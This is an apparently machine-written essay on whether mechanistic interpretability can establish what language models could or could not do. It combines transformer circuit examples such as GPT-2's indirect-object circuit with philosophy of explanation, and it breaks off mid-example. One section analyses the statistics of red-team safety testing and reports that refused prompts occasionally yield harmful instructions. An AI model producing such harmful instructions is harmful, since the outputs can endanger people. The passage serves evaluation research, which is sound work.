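# Can mechanistic explanations show what an AI model could or could not do?

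## What does it mean to say that a model could not do something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers take a trained network, look for the parts that matter to some behaviour, and try to work out what those parts compute. They aim for a mechanistic explanation, which explains what a system does in terms of its parts, their activities and their organisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biology, physics, cognitive science and economics all use explanations of this kind. They are attractive partly because knowing which parts produce an effect helps people to change it.

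Most of these explanations start from something a network has already done. But developers and regulators often want to know about things it has not done, such as how it would answer a request nobody has sent yet, or whether it could ever give working instructions for a weapon. Statements about what must, can or cannot happen are modal claims, and they are easy to confuse with one another. For example, "the model could not do that" may mean only that it never did so in testing, or it may mean that no prompt or retraining could ever make it do so.

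### Inside a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, and these change with the input.

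Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a residual stream, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so later layers work on the sum of what earlier ones contributed. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position.

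At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The closer a key matches the query, the larger the share of the head's attention its position gets. The head then adds up the values, another set of numbers from those positions, in proportion to the attention each position gets, and writes the result into the stream at the query's position. Changing a head's query therefore changes where the head gets its information.

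At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If token t has logit z_t, then

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is higher by d is e^d times as probable. The software that runs the model either takes the top-scoring token or samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

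If the software samples from the full distribution, every token has some chance of appearing, however tiny, because softmax uses exponentials, which are always greater than zero. Someone who claims that a model cannot output a word therefore has to say which event they are ruling out, such as the word having the highest logit.

### How researchers take a network apart

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They test this claim by intervention, which means setting part of the network to a chosen value and observing the effect. Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces a part's activation with its value from a run on a different input. If patching an attention head changes the prediction, the prediction depended on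 information that head carried.

Heads and neurons are not always good units for this work, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues describe the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions almost at right angles. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a set of activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They hope that each direction then corresponds to something a person can name.

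Researchers train a transcoder to replace an MLP's computation by producing the MLP's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a small number of active features. Both are replacement networks that only approximate what they replace.

### The indirect-object circuit

A standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible mistake is "John", the subject. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

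The team generated sentences of this kind from fifteen templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. But its average probability was only 49%, so a sampled continuation would be some other word about half the time. Success rates depend on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit that uses the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

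Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the attention heads responsible for the behavior. They used path patching, which changes a head's effect only along chosen paths. This separates the head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

In the sentence about the store, the process begins at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads there attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads supply the same information in more steps, using the output of Previous Token Heads. At the final word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) read the signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The Name Movers then attend less to both occurrences of "John" and mostly to "Mary", and they copy the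 name they attend to into the output. Negative Name Mover Heads counteract this copying and make the prediction less confident, while Backup Name Mover Heads take over if an experimenter disables the regular ones.

Separate experiments support several of these steps. To check that Name Movers copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team also found that the S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The position signal has the larger effect.

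The usual measure of how much of a behaviour the circuit accounts for is faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit matches what the full network computes. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the output of the remaining attention heads with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The average gap between the two logits changed by 0.46, or 13% of the original 3.56, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. This figure compares averages, so errors on individual sentences could cancel out. It also covers only attention heads, because the experiment left every MLP in place, and removing all the MLPs after the first makes the model fail at the task.

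### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a tester runs the sentence about the store and "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John". Let X be the opposite result, in which the subject's name gets the higher logit. The weakest claim the tester can make is that the model did not do X on this run, and reading the output is enough to establish it.

A different claim is that the model would not have done X if the sentence had been about Anna and Tom. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a stated condition had been different. Unlike counterfactuals about history, this one is easy to check, because it concerns a single input that the tester can run through the network.

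Things get harder when the claim covers many inputs at once. Write f(x) for what the network does on input x, and let S be a set of inputs. The claim is then:

for every x in the set S, f(x) is not X.

If S contains only the sentence already tested, the claim adds nothing to the observation. If S is all possible text, it includes misprints, poetry, computer code and passages written to confuse the model. A claim that holds for all of S also holds for every subset of S, but a claim that holds for a subset may not hold for all of S. A single counterexample in S refutes a claim about all of S.

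Wang and colleagues report figures that show how much the choice of S matters. They knew that the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, so they wrote passages that repeat both names. As a control, they wrote passages of the same length in which the extra sentence repeats only the subject's name.

| Sentences in S | Share in which the subject's name came out ahead |
|---|---|
| Subject twice, indirect object once (the original task) | 0.7% |
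| Subject three times, indirect object once | 0.4% |
| Subject twice, indirect object twice | 23.4% |

Strictly speaking, "the model never does X" is false for all three sets. It is adequate as a rough description of the first two, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it for the third.

The fourth claim is that the model would not do X even if someone altered it. More precisely, g(x) is not X for every x in S and every network g in a set A of altered networks. A might contain every version of GPT-2 small with one head ablated, or every version that a day of further training could produce. A model that does not do X on any prompt may still do X after a little retraining. Without some limit on A, the claim would be false, because anyone can exchange the output weights for "Mary" and "John" and swap the predictions.

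A claim that a model could not do something is incomplete without the set of inputs, internal changes or retrainings over which the speaker means it to hold.

### Which facts stay fixed

Philosophers noticed the same ambiguity in the word "can" long before anyone asked about language models. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) proposed that something can happen if it is "compossible with certain facts", meaning that it and those facts could hold together. Context determines which facts count, though not always clearly. An ape cannot speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but not relative to the further fact that he had never learned it. Both statements about Lewis are true, and they do not conflict because the second takes more facts into account.

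The example applies to networks with almost no change. Suppose a model's training data contained no Finnish and the model cannot produce a Finnish sentence. It cannot write Finnish relative to its weights, but it can relative to its architecture if the same arrangement of layers and heads could write Finnish with different weights.

One can also hold too much fixed. The weights, the input and the outcome of the random draw together determine the output, so if all three are fixed, a model cannot do anything except what it does, and "did not" always implies "could not". Lewis discusses a fatalist who reasons similarly about people, arguing that a man cannot vote Republican next autumn because it was already true centuries ago that he would not. Lewis replied that this fact, though true, is irrelevant to what the man can do. He also observed that a marksman who misses through bad luck was still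 able to hit the target. The interesting claims about what a network could do allow at least the input to vary.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, argues against Lewis that logical compatibility is too weak a condition for ability. It is not contradictory for a man to speak Finnish without ever having learned it, so by the letter of Lewis's definition he can speak it. Compatibility with an unrelated fact, such as who is President, does not give anyone an ability either.

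The Finnish objection is much weaker for networks, because the weights and the input determine the logits by arithmetic and exclude every other result. The point about unrelated facts still applies. Even if X is compatible with everything researchers know about a circuit, the model may be unable to do it. The direct way to show that the model can do X is to find an input in S on which it does.

Philosophers also dispute what it means to say that an agent can do something. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, grants that the compatibility analysis works well for "Hydrangeas can grow here", where the relevant facts are soil and climate, but finds that it appears to face problems with people's abilities. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a review of the debate fifty years on, agrees with Lewis that the meaning of "can" shifts with context. He also defends a narrower sense,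 taken from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, in which people can do something only if they would, or at least might, succeed by trying. Claims about a network's outputs over a set S are more like the claim about hydrangeas, because they can be assessed without deciding whether a model tries to do anything.

"Possible" can also describe what someone knows, which causes confusion here. "For all we know, the model does not do X" is a claim about someone's evidence, and it can become false when a tester finds a new prompt, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The truth of "the model cannot do X" depends on the network, not on whether anyone has looked.

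### Why passing tests does not establish "never"

The obvious way to support a "never" is to try many inputs and find no failures. Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from some distribution and X does not occur once. If the true rate of X is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

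For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication in a procedure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. A model that responded harmfully to one prompt in a thousand on average would still give no harmful responses in 59% of such tests.

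More tests lower the bound, but no finite number brings it to zero. The failure rate that tests can't rule out matters at the scale on which companies run these systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.57% would mean 5.7 million failures in every billion queries. Checking every input would settle the question if S were small. This is infeasible for open text, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 different inputs of just twenty tokens.

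The 3/n rule also assumes that tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. For 520 prompts, the effective sample is roughly 150, which raises the bound to about 2%.

Because a model's output can vary randomly, one clean answer to a prompt does not show that the next will be clean. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples. But three clean samples from one prompt are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63% on that prompt. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts that models usually refuse have a small chance of producing useful instructions for something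 harmful.

They measure those small probabilities and extrapolate from the largest of them. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. The method extends a test far beyond the queries that were run, but it forecasts only rates, and it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

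That assumption matters more than sample size. Kaur argues that all the harm could lie in one region of inputs, which the test distribution almost never reaches and real users reach nearly all the time. The test could then find no failures while the model fails constantly in use. Without some reason to link the two distributions, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. GPT-2 small is a mild example. Someone who sampled only from the original templates would estimate an error rate of 0.7%, however many samples they took, and would learn nothing about the 23.4% error rate when both names occur twice.

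Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no finite set of behavioural tests can fully capture how a model will act in unforeseen circumstances, and they take this as a reason to study the model's internal mechanisms. Their definition of understanding a network includes using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. A model uses the same weights on tested and untested inputs, so a correct account of what those weights compute could in principle extend to untested inputs.

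## How does explaining why something happened differ from explaining why it had to?

A researcher can correctly explain why a network produced one output and still be unable to predict its response to the next prompt. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar gap for decades. Some think that explaining an event always means saying something about its causes. Others think an explanation can instead show that the event had to happen.

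### Causal histories and inner mechanisms

Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that every event has a long and complicated history of causes, and that people explain the event by describing part of that history. He denied that particular events have any other kind of explanation. In his view, people explain a general kind of event, such as the lighting of struck matches, by describing what the causal histories of those events have in common.

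A causal-history explanation is about an event that happened. Ice on a bend may explain why a car left the road, but it doesn't follow that every car must leave the road there, or that no car could do so in dry weather. To learn about other cars, we need more information, such as how tyres grip ice at different speeds.

Wesley Salmon, who also thought that explanations describe the causal structure of the world, distinguished two aspects of explanation in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the etiological aspect is the history that led to an event, and the constitutive aspect is the causal mechanism inside the thing itself. Suppose a nerve cell fires when someone touches a hot pan. The etiological explanation includes the touch, while the constitutive explanation describes how channels in the cell's membrane open and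 close in turn and let ions across.

Later philosophers of mechanism developed the constitutive side. Most of them hold that a mechanism's parts help make it up rather than cause it, as ion channels help make up a nerve cell. A constitutive explanation covers more than one event, because the same parts work in the same way each time the cell fires. But it still describes how something happens and need not rule anything out, just as knowing how a key opens a lock does not show that nothing else can open it.

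### Explaining by structure

Some explanations refer to an arrangement that limits what can happen. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) develops an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. Why does she get it?

"Because her exam was original and thoughtful" is not a good enough answer. In an ordinary class, several students could earn As with exams like that. In this one, Mary got the A because her exam was the best, so the explanation has to compare her with the other students. Garfinkel's point is that the curve changes the set of outcomes among which an explanation has to discriminate. If the teacher could give each of the fifty students any of the three grades, there would be 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, possible results.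 The curve allows only

50! / (1! × 24! × 25!) ≈ 3 × 10^15

of them, fewer than one in 200 million, and none of these contains a second A. An account that treated Mary's grade and her classmate Bob's as independent would be wrong about what was possible.

Haslanger generalises from this, describing structures as complex wholes whose parts constrain one another. She argues that one can often explain what a part does by explaining what the whole does. In her example, she puts a treat inside a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. One could explain why the treat is in the gully by tracing its every movement, but it is easier, and in many ways better, to say that the treat was in a ball that rolled there. This explanation would still have been correct if she had thrown the ball higher or with some spin, or if the wind had been stronger. It would probably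 have failed if the treat had been inside a cube, and it would not work for a treat in a loose handful, because those treats do not constrain each other.

Haslanger is mainly interested in social structures. She describes an imaginary couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and free of prejudice about who should look after children. They have a baby in a place where they cannot afford childcare and where women earn, on average, 75% of what men earn. Lisa gives up her job. Her decision is part of the causal history, but so is Larry's decision to keep his job, and they could not both have stopped working. Another woman in the same position would probably do the same, even if she had a different personality and upbringing. Haslanger's explanation therefore covers people whose histories have little in common.

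Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a related idea called program explanation. A higher-level property can explain an effect by ensuring that some lower-level cause or other will produce it, without producing the effect itself. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, mentions two of their examples. In one, boiling water cracks a flask. A particular collision between a water molecule and the glass started the crack, but the explanation that cites boiling water doesn't specify which one. Without that collision, another would very likely have done the same. In the other example, a square peg with sides of length L fails to pass through a round hole of diameter L. The peg's squareness explains the failure, although forces between particular molecules stop it.

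Haslanger considers Jackson and Pettit's account of program explanation inadequate, though she does not argue the point. Lange counts their examples as causal explanations that omit details. An explanation can be very abstract and still be causal, as the peg example shows. The peg's diagonal is about 1.4 L, wider than the hole, so geometry rules out its passing through if it keeps its shape. But whether it keeps its shape depends on what it is made of, and a soft rubber peg might go through.

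### Failures that could not have been successes

Lange argues that some explanations are non-causal. His simplest case is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, not because she did something wrong.

Another of Lange's cases is the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735 the city had four areas of land connected by seven bridges, and nobody had managed a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Passing through an area uses two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. There can be at most two of these. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the other three had three each, so no route could work. Lange contrasts this with a city where someone stands ready to shoot anyone who tries to cross a particular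 bridge. That would also explain why nobody completes the walk, but as an ordinary causal explanation.

His third case is the trefoil knot, a simple knot in a closed loop. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can untie it without cutting the loop. Someone might have stopped trying to untie one because the rope was too hot to hold, but every attempt had to fail, whatever happened during it.

Lange says that people failed in all three cases because success was impossible, and that the impossibility is stronger than any that causal laws could produce. Even if the laws of physics had been different, 23 would still not have been divisible by three. He calls such explanations distinctively mathematical. They draw on facts that are more necessary than ordinary causal laws, such as the truths of arithmetic, and on contingent facts that the question treats as part of the task, such as the number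 of strawberries and the layout of the bridges. If a bridge fell down halfway through a walk, the walk would not count as an attempt at the original puzzle.

A follower of Lewis could reply that the number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. The arithmetic also gives information about causal histories, because it implies that no causal process ever divides 23 uncut things equally into three groups. Lange accepts both points but says that every fact gives some information about causes. The fact that the cat is on the mat, for example, implies that nothing has been caused by its being elsewhere. In his view, the arithmetic explains the failure because of what it rules out in any world, even one without causal processes.

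A more elaborate example, the double pendulum, shows what Lange thinks causal explanations miss. It consists of one pendulum hanging from the weight of another, and two angles, α and β, describe its position. It is in equilibrium wherever a small change in either angle leaves its potential energy U(α, β) unchanged to first order. For the simplest design, one can give a causal explanation of why there are four equilibrium positions by writing down the forces of gravity and finding that equilibrium occurs exactly when sin α = sin β = 0.

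There is also an explanation that ignores the forces. Each angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so together the possible positions form the surface of a doughnut. For any smooth function on such a surface whose flat points are all ordinary minimums, maximums or saddles, the numbers of these points satisfy

N_min − N_saddle + N_max = 0.

The double pendulum's energy must have at least one minimum and one maximum, so it must also have at least two saddles, which makes at least four equilibrium positions. The same argument applies to double pendulums with uneven weights or with springs attached, even though their energy functions are quite different. Calculating the forces in two such pendulums would explain the equilibrium positions of each, but it would look like a coincidence that both have at least four. Lange argues that only the mathematical explanation shows why this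 is not a coincidence.

This explanation relies on the physical law that a system is in equilibrium when the net force on each part is zero. Lange still classes the explanation as non-causal because, in his view, the law belongs to a framework that every possible force has to fit, so it would hold whatever forces existed.

Often only a small part of what people want to explain is mathematically necessary. Some cicadas live for a prime number of years, and biologists have suggested that this helps them avoid predators that also appear in cycles. A 13-year cicada meets a four-year predator once every 52 years, while a 12-year cicada would meet it every 12 years. Lange says that arithmetic explains why the prime cycle leads to fewer meetings. But the explanation of why cicadas have prime cycles is causal, because it depends on natural selection.

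Lange connects his account to Salmon's contrast between conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, to explain an event is to show that, given the other circumstances, it had to happen. Salmon rejected this view because it does not fit statistical explanations, in which the event might not have happened. Lange replies that the objection shows only that some explanations are not modal, which is compatible with his claim that some are.

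### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, found a problem with Lange's criteria. Suppose the mother did share her strawberries equally among her three children. One could then argue that she didn't have 23 strawberries because she divided them equally among three children and 23 is not divisible by three. This argument has the same form and uses the same arithmetic as Lange's, and its conclusion follows just as surely, but it is a bad explanation. The number of strawberries she had depended on how many she picked or bought, not on how she later shared them out.

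Craver and Povich reverse the other examples in the same way. The fact that a man untied his shoelace does not explain why it did not contain a trefoil knot, and the fact that a woman crossed every bridge in a town exactly once does not explain why the town has those bridges. Craver and Povich say that the reversed arguments give evidence for their conclusions without explaining them, much as a fossil is evidence that an animal existed but does not explain why it did. Since the mathematics is the same in both directions, they conclude that something else must make the original versions explanatory, and they suggest facts about the world, such as the fact that the children's portions come from the pile and not the other way round.

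Lange replied in 2018 that his account already excludes the reversals, because in a genuine explanation people understand the contingent fact to be part of what makes the task what it is. Having a trefoil knot is part of what makes something an attempt to untie a trefoil knot, but Terry's success in untying his shoelace is not part of what makes it the shoelace it is.

Craver and Povich had anticipated a defence like this. They pointed out that one can ask, "Why doesn't Terry have a trefoil knot in the shoelace he untied?" This question takes it for granted that he untied the shoelace, just as Lange's takes the knot for granted. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (Povich, 2020) responds to Lange's reply by arguing that the idea of being constitutive of a task is too obscure to rule out the reversals. On Povich's account, Lange would have to exclude them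 by a special rule, or else say that tasks and arrangements have real essences that don't depend on how anyone understands them.

Povich blocks the reversals differently, in a way he summarises in *A Conventionalist Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*. He asks what would follow if the mathematics were different. If trefoil knots were equivalent to unknotted loops, Terry's trefoil knot would be equivalent to one too. But it would not follow that any knot Terry could untie would be a trefoil. Only the original explanation, therefore, rests on a fact that depends on mathematics alone. This seems the better diagnosis, although it requires reasoning about what would be true if a mathematical truth were false, which is controversial.

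Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) object more broadly, in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, that the necessity in these examples depends on contingent assumptions that Lange has moved into the question. In one example, some pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature at any moment. The difference between the temperature where you are and the temperature at the opposite point has the reverse sign once you are halfway round the equator, so somewhere in between it must be zero. This argument works only if temperature varies continuously, which is an assumption about the physical world. Lange (2025) replies, in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, that their objections do not show that his account is inconsistent or that such explanations are too common to matter.

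The participants in this debate agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether it explains anything and, if so, in which direction. Someone who wants to know what a network could do can reason validly in both directions. If certain weights make an output impossible, the output will not occur, so if it does occur, the weights do not make it impossible. This does not explain why the weights are as they are.

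The warning from Jha and colleagues matters more in practice, because claims about networks rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. For example, softmax provably gives every token a probability greater than zero, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Software that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds a token's probability to zero if the token's logit is more than about 104 below the highest.

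### Structures as causes

Some philosophers accept that structures explain outcomes but see no need to go beyond causation. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, describes Jason, who takes the first bus of the morning to a factory job that starts at six. The city cancels the route. Jason has no other way to get to work on time and his employer has no other shifts, so he loses the job. Ross uses a standard test for causation, which is whether changing one thing would change the other. If the bus had been running, Jason would have kept his job, so the lack of a bus was a cause of his losing it.

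Ross objects to Haslanger's idea that we explain what a part does by citing the whole it belongs to. Jason also belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and none of these explains why he lost his job. It is also impossible to test whether the ball's position causes the treat's position by moving one and watching the other, because moving the ball moves the treat too. Ross accepts the other part of Haslanger's view, that structures explain by constraining.

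She calls such a structure a causal constraint. It is a cause that also limits which outcomes are possible. People usually think of it as external to the process it limits. It changes slowly compared with the other causes, and it shapes the outcome without triggering it. She illustrates the last point with an example from Fred Dretske, who distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A switch is wired either to a light or to a bell. Flipping the switch triggers the outcome, but the wiring determines whether that outcome is light or sound. While the switch is wired to the bell, it cannot turn on the light.

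Ross therefore thinks that a causal explanation can show which outcomes are possible and which are impossible. This impossibility is weaker than the kind Lange describes, since an electrician can make the switch control the light in a few minutes, while nobody can make 23 divisible by three. Ross leaves open whether some structural explanations are non-causal, so her view conflicts with Lange's only over particular cases.

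### Three explanations of a language model

Researchers who study networks give explanations of all these kinds. The clearest examples of causal histories are attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its researchers trained transcoders to stand in for a model's MLPs and then traced how the model processed a single prompt. An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the transcoder features active on that prompt, the most likely outputs and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each arrow shows how much one node contributed directly to another. The researchers then removed the nodes that had little influence on the output.

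In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features related to Dallas led to features related to Texas, which combined with features related to capitals to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features related to California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

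The graph gives information about how one answer came about, which is what Lewis required of an explanation. It does not show that the model would take the same steps if the question were worded differently. It also leaves out inactive features, even any that would have changed the answer if they had become active. The method fixes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt, so the graph does not explain why the heads attended where they did. The swap to California adds a counterfactual, but only for the same prompt.

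A circuit for a task belongs on the constitutive side of Salmon's division. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small are meant to explain how the model completes a whole family of sentences about two people, and the explanation for any one sentence is an instance of that general account. The account may still be incomplete. Philosophers have had a similar argument about Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without explaining how the channels' molecules opened and closed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver called the model a mechanism sketch. Others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. By Craver's standard, the indirect-object circuit is also a sketch, because Wang's team left the MLPs running without explaining what they contributed.

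A circuit can also mislead someone who treats it as a list of everything that could produce the behaviour. If an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads, their backups take over, much as another collision would have cracked Jackson and Pettit's flask. The Name Movers produced the answer on a normal run, but it is wrong to infer that the model could not have produced it without them. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from a mechanism about what would happen otherwise.

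A structural explanation of a network applies to every run. An attention head in GPT-2 gets information only from its own position and earlier ones. Suppose someone adds "because she was thirsty" to the end of the sentence about Mary and John, and finds that the logits computed at the word "to" are exactly the same as before. A list of everything each head did would cover only those two runs, whereas the restriction on attention means that no later word could have affected those logits, whatever the word was and whatever weights training had produced.

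The softmax function is another example, similar to Garfinkel's curve. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. Only one token can rank first, unless there is a tie. The fact that several heads raised the logit of "Mary" is therefore not enough to explain why it came first, since those heads might have raised the logit of "John" even more. An explanation needs to compare the two logits, as Wang and colleagues did by measuring the gap between them.

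Ross's description of a causal constraint fits a model's weights fairly well. The weights stay the same while people use the model, they limit what it can output, and a prompt triggers the output that they shape. However, they are not external to the process in the way that a bus timetable is external to Jason. Changing the weights can change the outputs, so they can easily be called causes. It is harder to say whether the limit on attention is a cause or part of what makes something a model of this type, and the dispute about what is constitutive of a task applies here too. For a claim about what a model could do, how long the constraint lasts matters more. A limit that comes from particular weights may disappear with retraining, while one that comes from the architecture remains until someone builds a different kind of network.

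Salmon's objection to the modal conception also applies to language models. The weights and the prompt determine the logits, so one can explain why the logits had to be what they were. If the software then samples a word at random and draws "Mary", one can explain from the weights and the prompt only why "Mary" had a certain probability, not why the software had to draw it.

These explanations mostly answer different questions. An attribution graph might explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" in this sentence. The circuit explains how the model completes such sentences in general, and the limit on attention explains why no text added afterwards could change the result. Haslanger likewise argues that Dretske's triggering and structuring causes need not compete, because they explain different things.

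The two kinds of explanation can compete when the question is about a pattern. Lange discusses Philip Kitcher's example of births in London, where more boys than girls were born in each of 82 successive years. Someone could in principle list the causes of every birth, but Kitcher argued that this would not show that the pattern was more than a gigantic coincidence. R. A. Fisher's evolutionary explanation does show that it was more than a coincidence.

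Suppose testers run ten thousand prompts and a certain token never ranks first. They could draw an attribution graph for each prompt, showing why some other token ranked first. But a model's output weights can make it impossible for a token to rank first on any input. If that is true of this token, every graph may be accurate, yet together they will make it look as if the token merely happened not to rank first. If the weights do allow it to rank first, there may be no further explanation beyond the graphs, and the token could rank first on the next prompt.

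## Which counterfactuals does a circuit support?

Researchers who find a circuit usually want to say not only that its parts were active on a certain run, but also what the model would have done if one of those parts had been missing or had carried different information. Philosophers disagree about whether describing a mechanism already involves such counterfactual claims.

James Woodward argued in 2002 that a mechanism supports counterfactuals. On his account, the behavior of each part must follow a relation that still holds when someone intervenes. Suppose a thermostat opens a valve whenever its sensor reads below 18 degrees. The valve should then open when an engineer holds ice against the sensor, not only when the room cools by itself. Woodward also required that it be possible to change one part's relation without changing the others. Fitting a different valve, for example, should not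 alter how the sensor responds to temperature.

Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen thought an account of mechanisms doesn't need counterfactuals. In their view, mechanisms consist of things engaged in activities such as pushing, binding and opening, and a causal claim is about what those activities actually did. Bogen accepted that asking what would happen under other conditions helps scientists design experiments, but he denied that the answers make causal claims true. He also pointed out that if a process is partly random, there may be no fact about what it would have done.

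Part of this dispute is easy to settle for neural networks. An attention head's weights determine its output for every possible input, so there is always a fact about what the head would have done. But a researcher's summary of the head, such as "it copies names", is the kind of relation Woodward had in mind, and it may fail on inputs that nobody has tried. Bogen's emphasis on what actually happened is still useful, because a head can help produce an answer that the model would have given even without it.

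### Which parts belong to the mechanism

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. Damage to the hippocampus makes rats worse at finding their way through a maze, and putting a rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. Testing in both directions excludes things the behaviour merely depends on. A rat also needs a working liver to run a maze, but its liver does much the same thing whether or not the rat is finding its way.

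To apply the test to an attention head, a researcher can ablate the head and see whether the answer changes, then give the model a prompt that calls for the behaviour and see whether the head's activity changes. Critics of Craver objected that nobody can change a whole behaviour without directly changing some of its parts, and Ross raised the same difficulty about the treat inside the ball. The objection is clearly right about networks, because the only way to make a model pick out an indirect object is to give it a suitable prompt, and the prompt acts on the heads before there is any behaviour. The second half of the test therefore shows what the head responds to, not that the behaviour as a whole affects the head.

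Craver counted a part as relevant if changing the part changes how the system performs a task and having the system perform the task changes the part. He counted it as irrelevant if neither is true. These conditions don't settle whether a part is relevant when it responds to the task but removing it makes no difference to performance.

A head that passes the test could still be doing any of several jobs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. It recommends that researchers state what operation they think the component performs, then work out which other quantities should and should not change after an intervention.

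### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention is a kind of patching that can test such a claim. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it adds x and y first. The proposed algorithm is

P = x + y, output = P + z.

The researcher also has to say where the network keeps P. Suppose the guess is a group of neurons called L. The test then has four steps:

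1. Run the network on a base input, such as (2, 3, 4). It outputs 9.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (3, 5, 8). It outputs 16. Save the activations of L.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations of L with the saved ones, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P is 8 for the source input, so the algorithm outputs 8 + 4 = 12.

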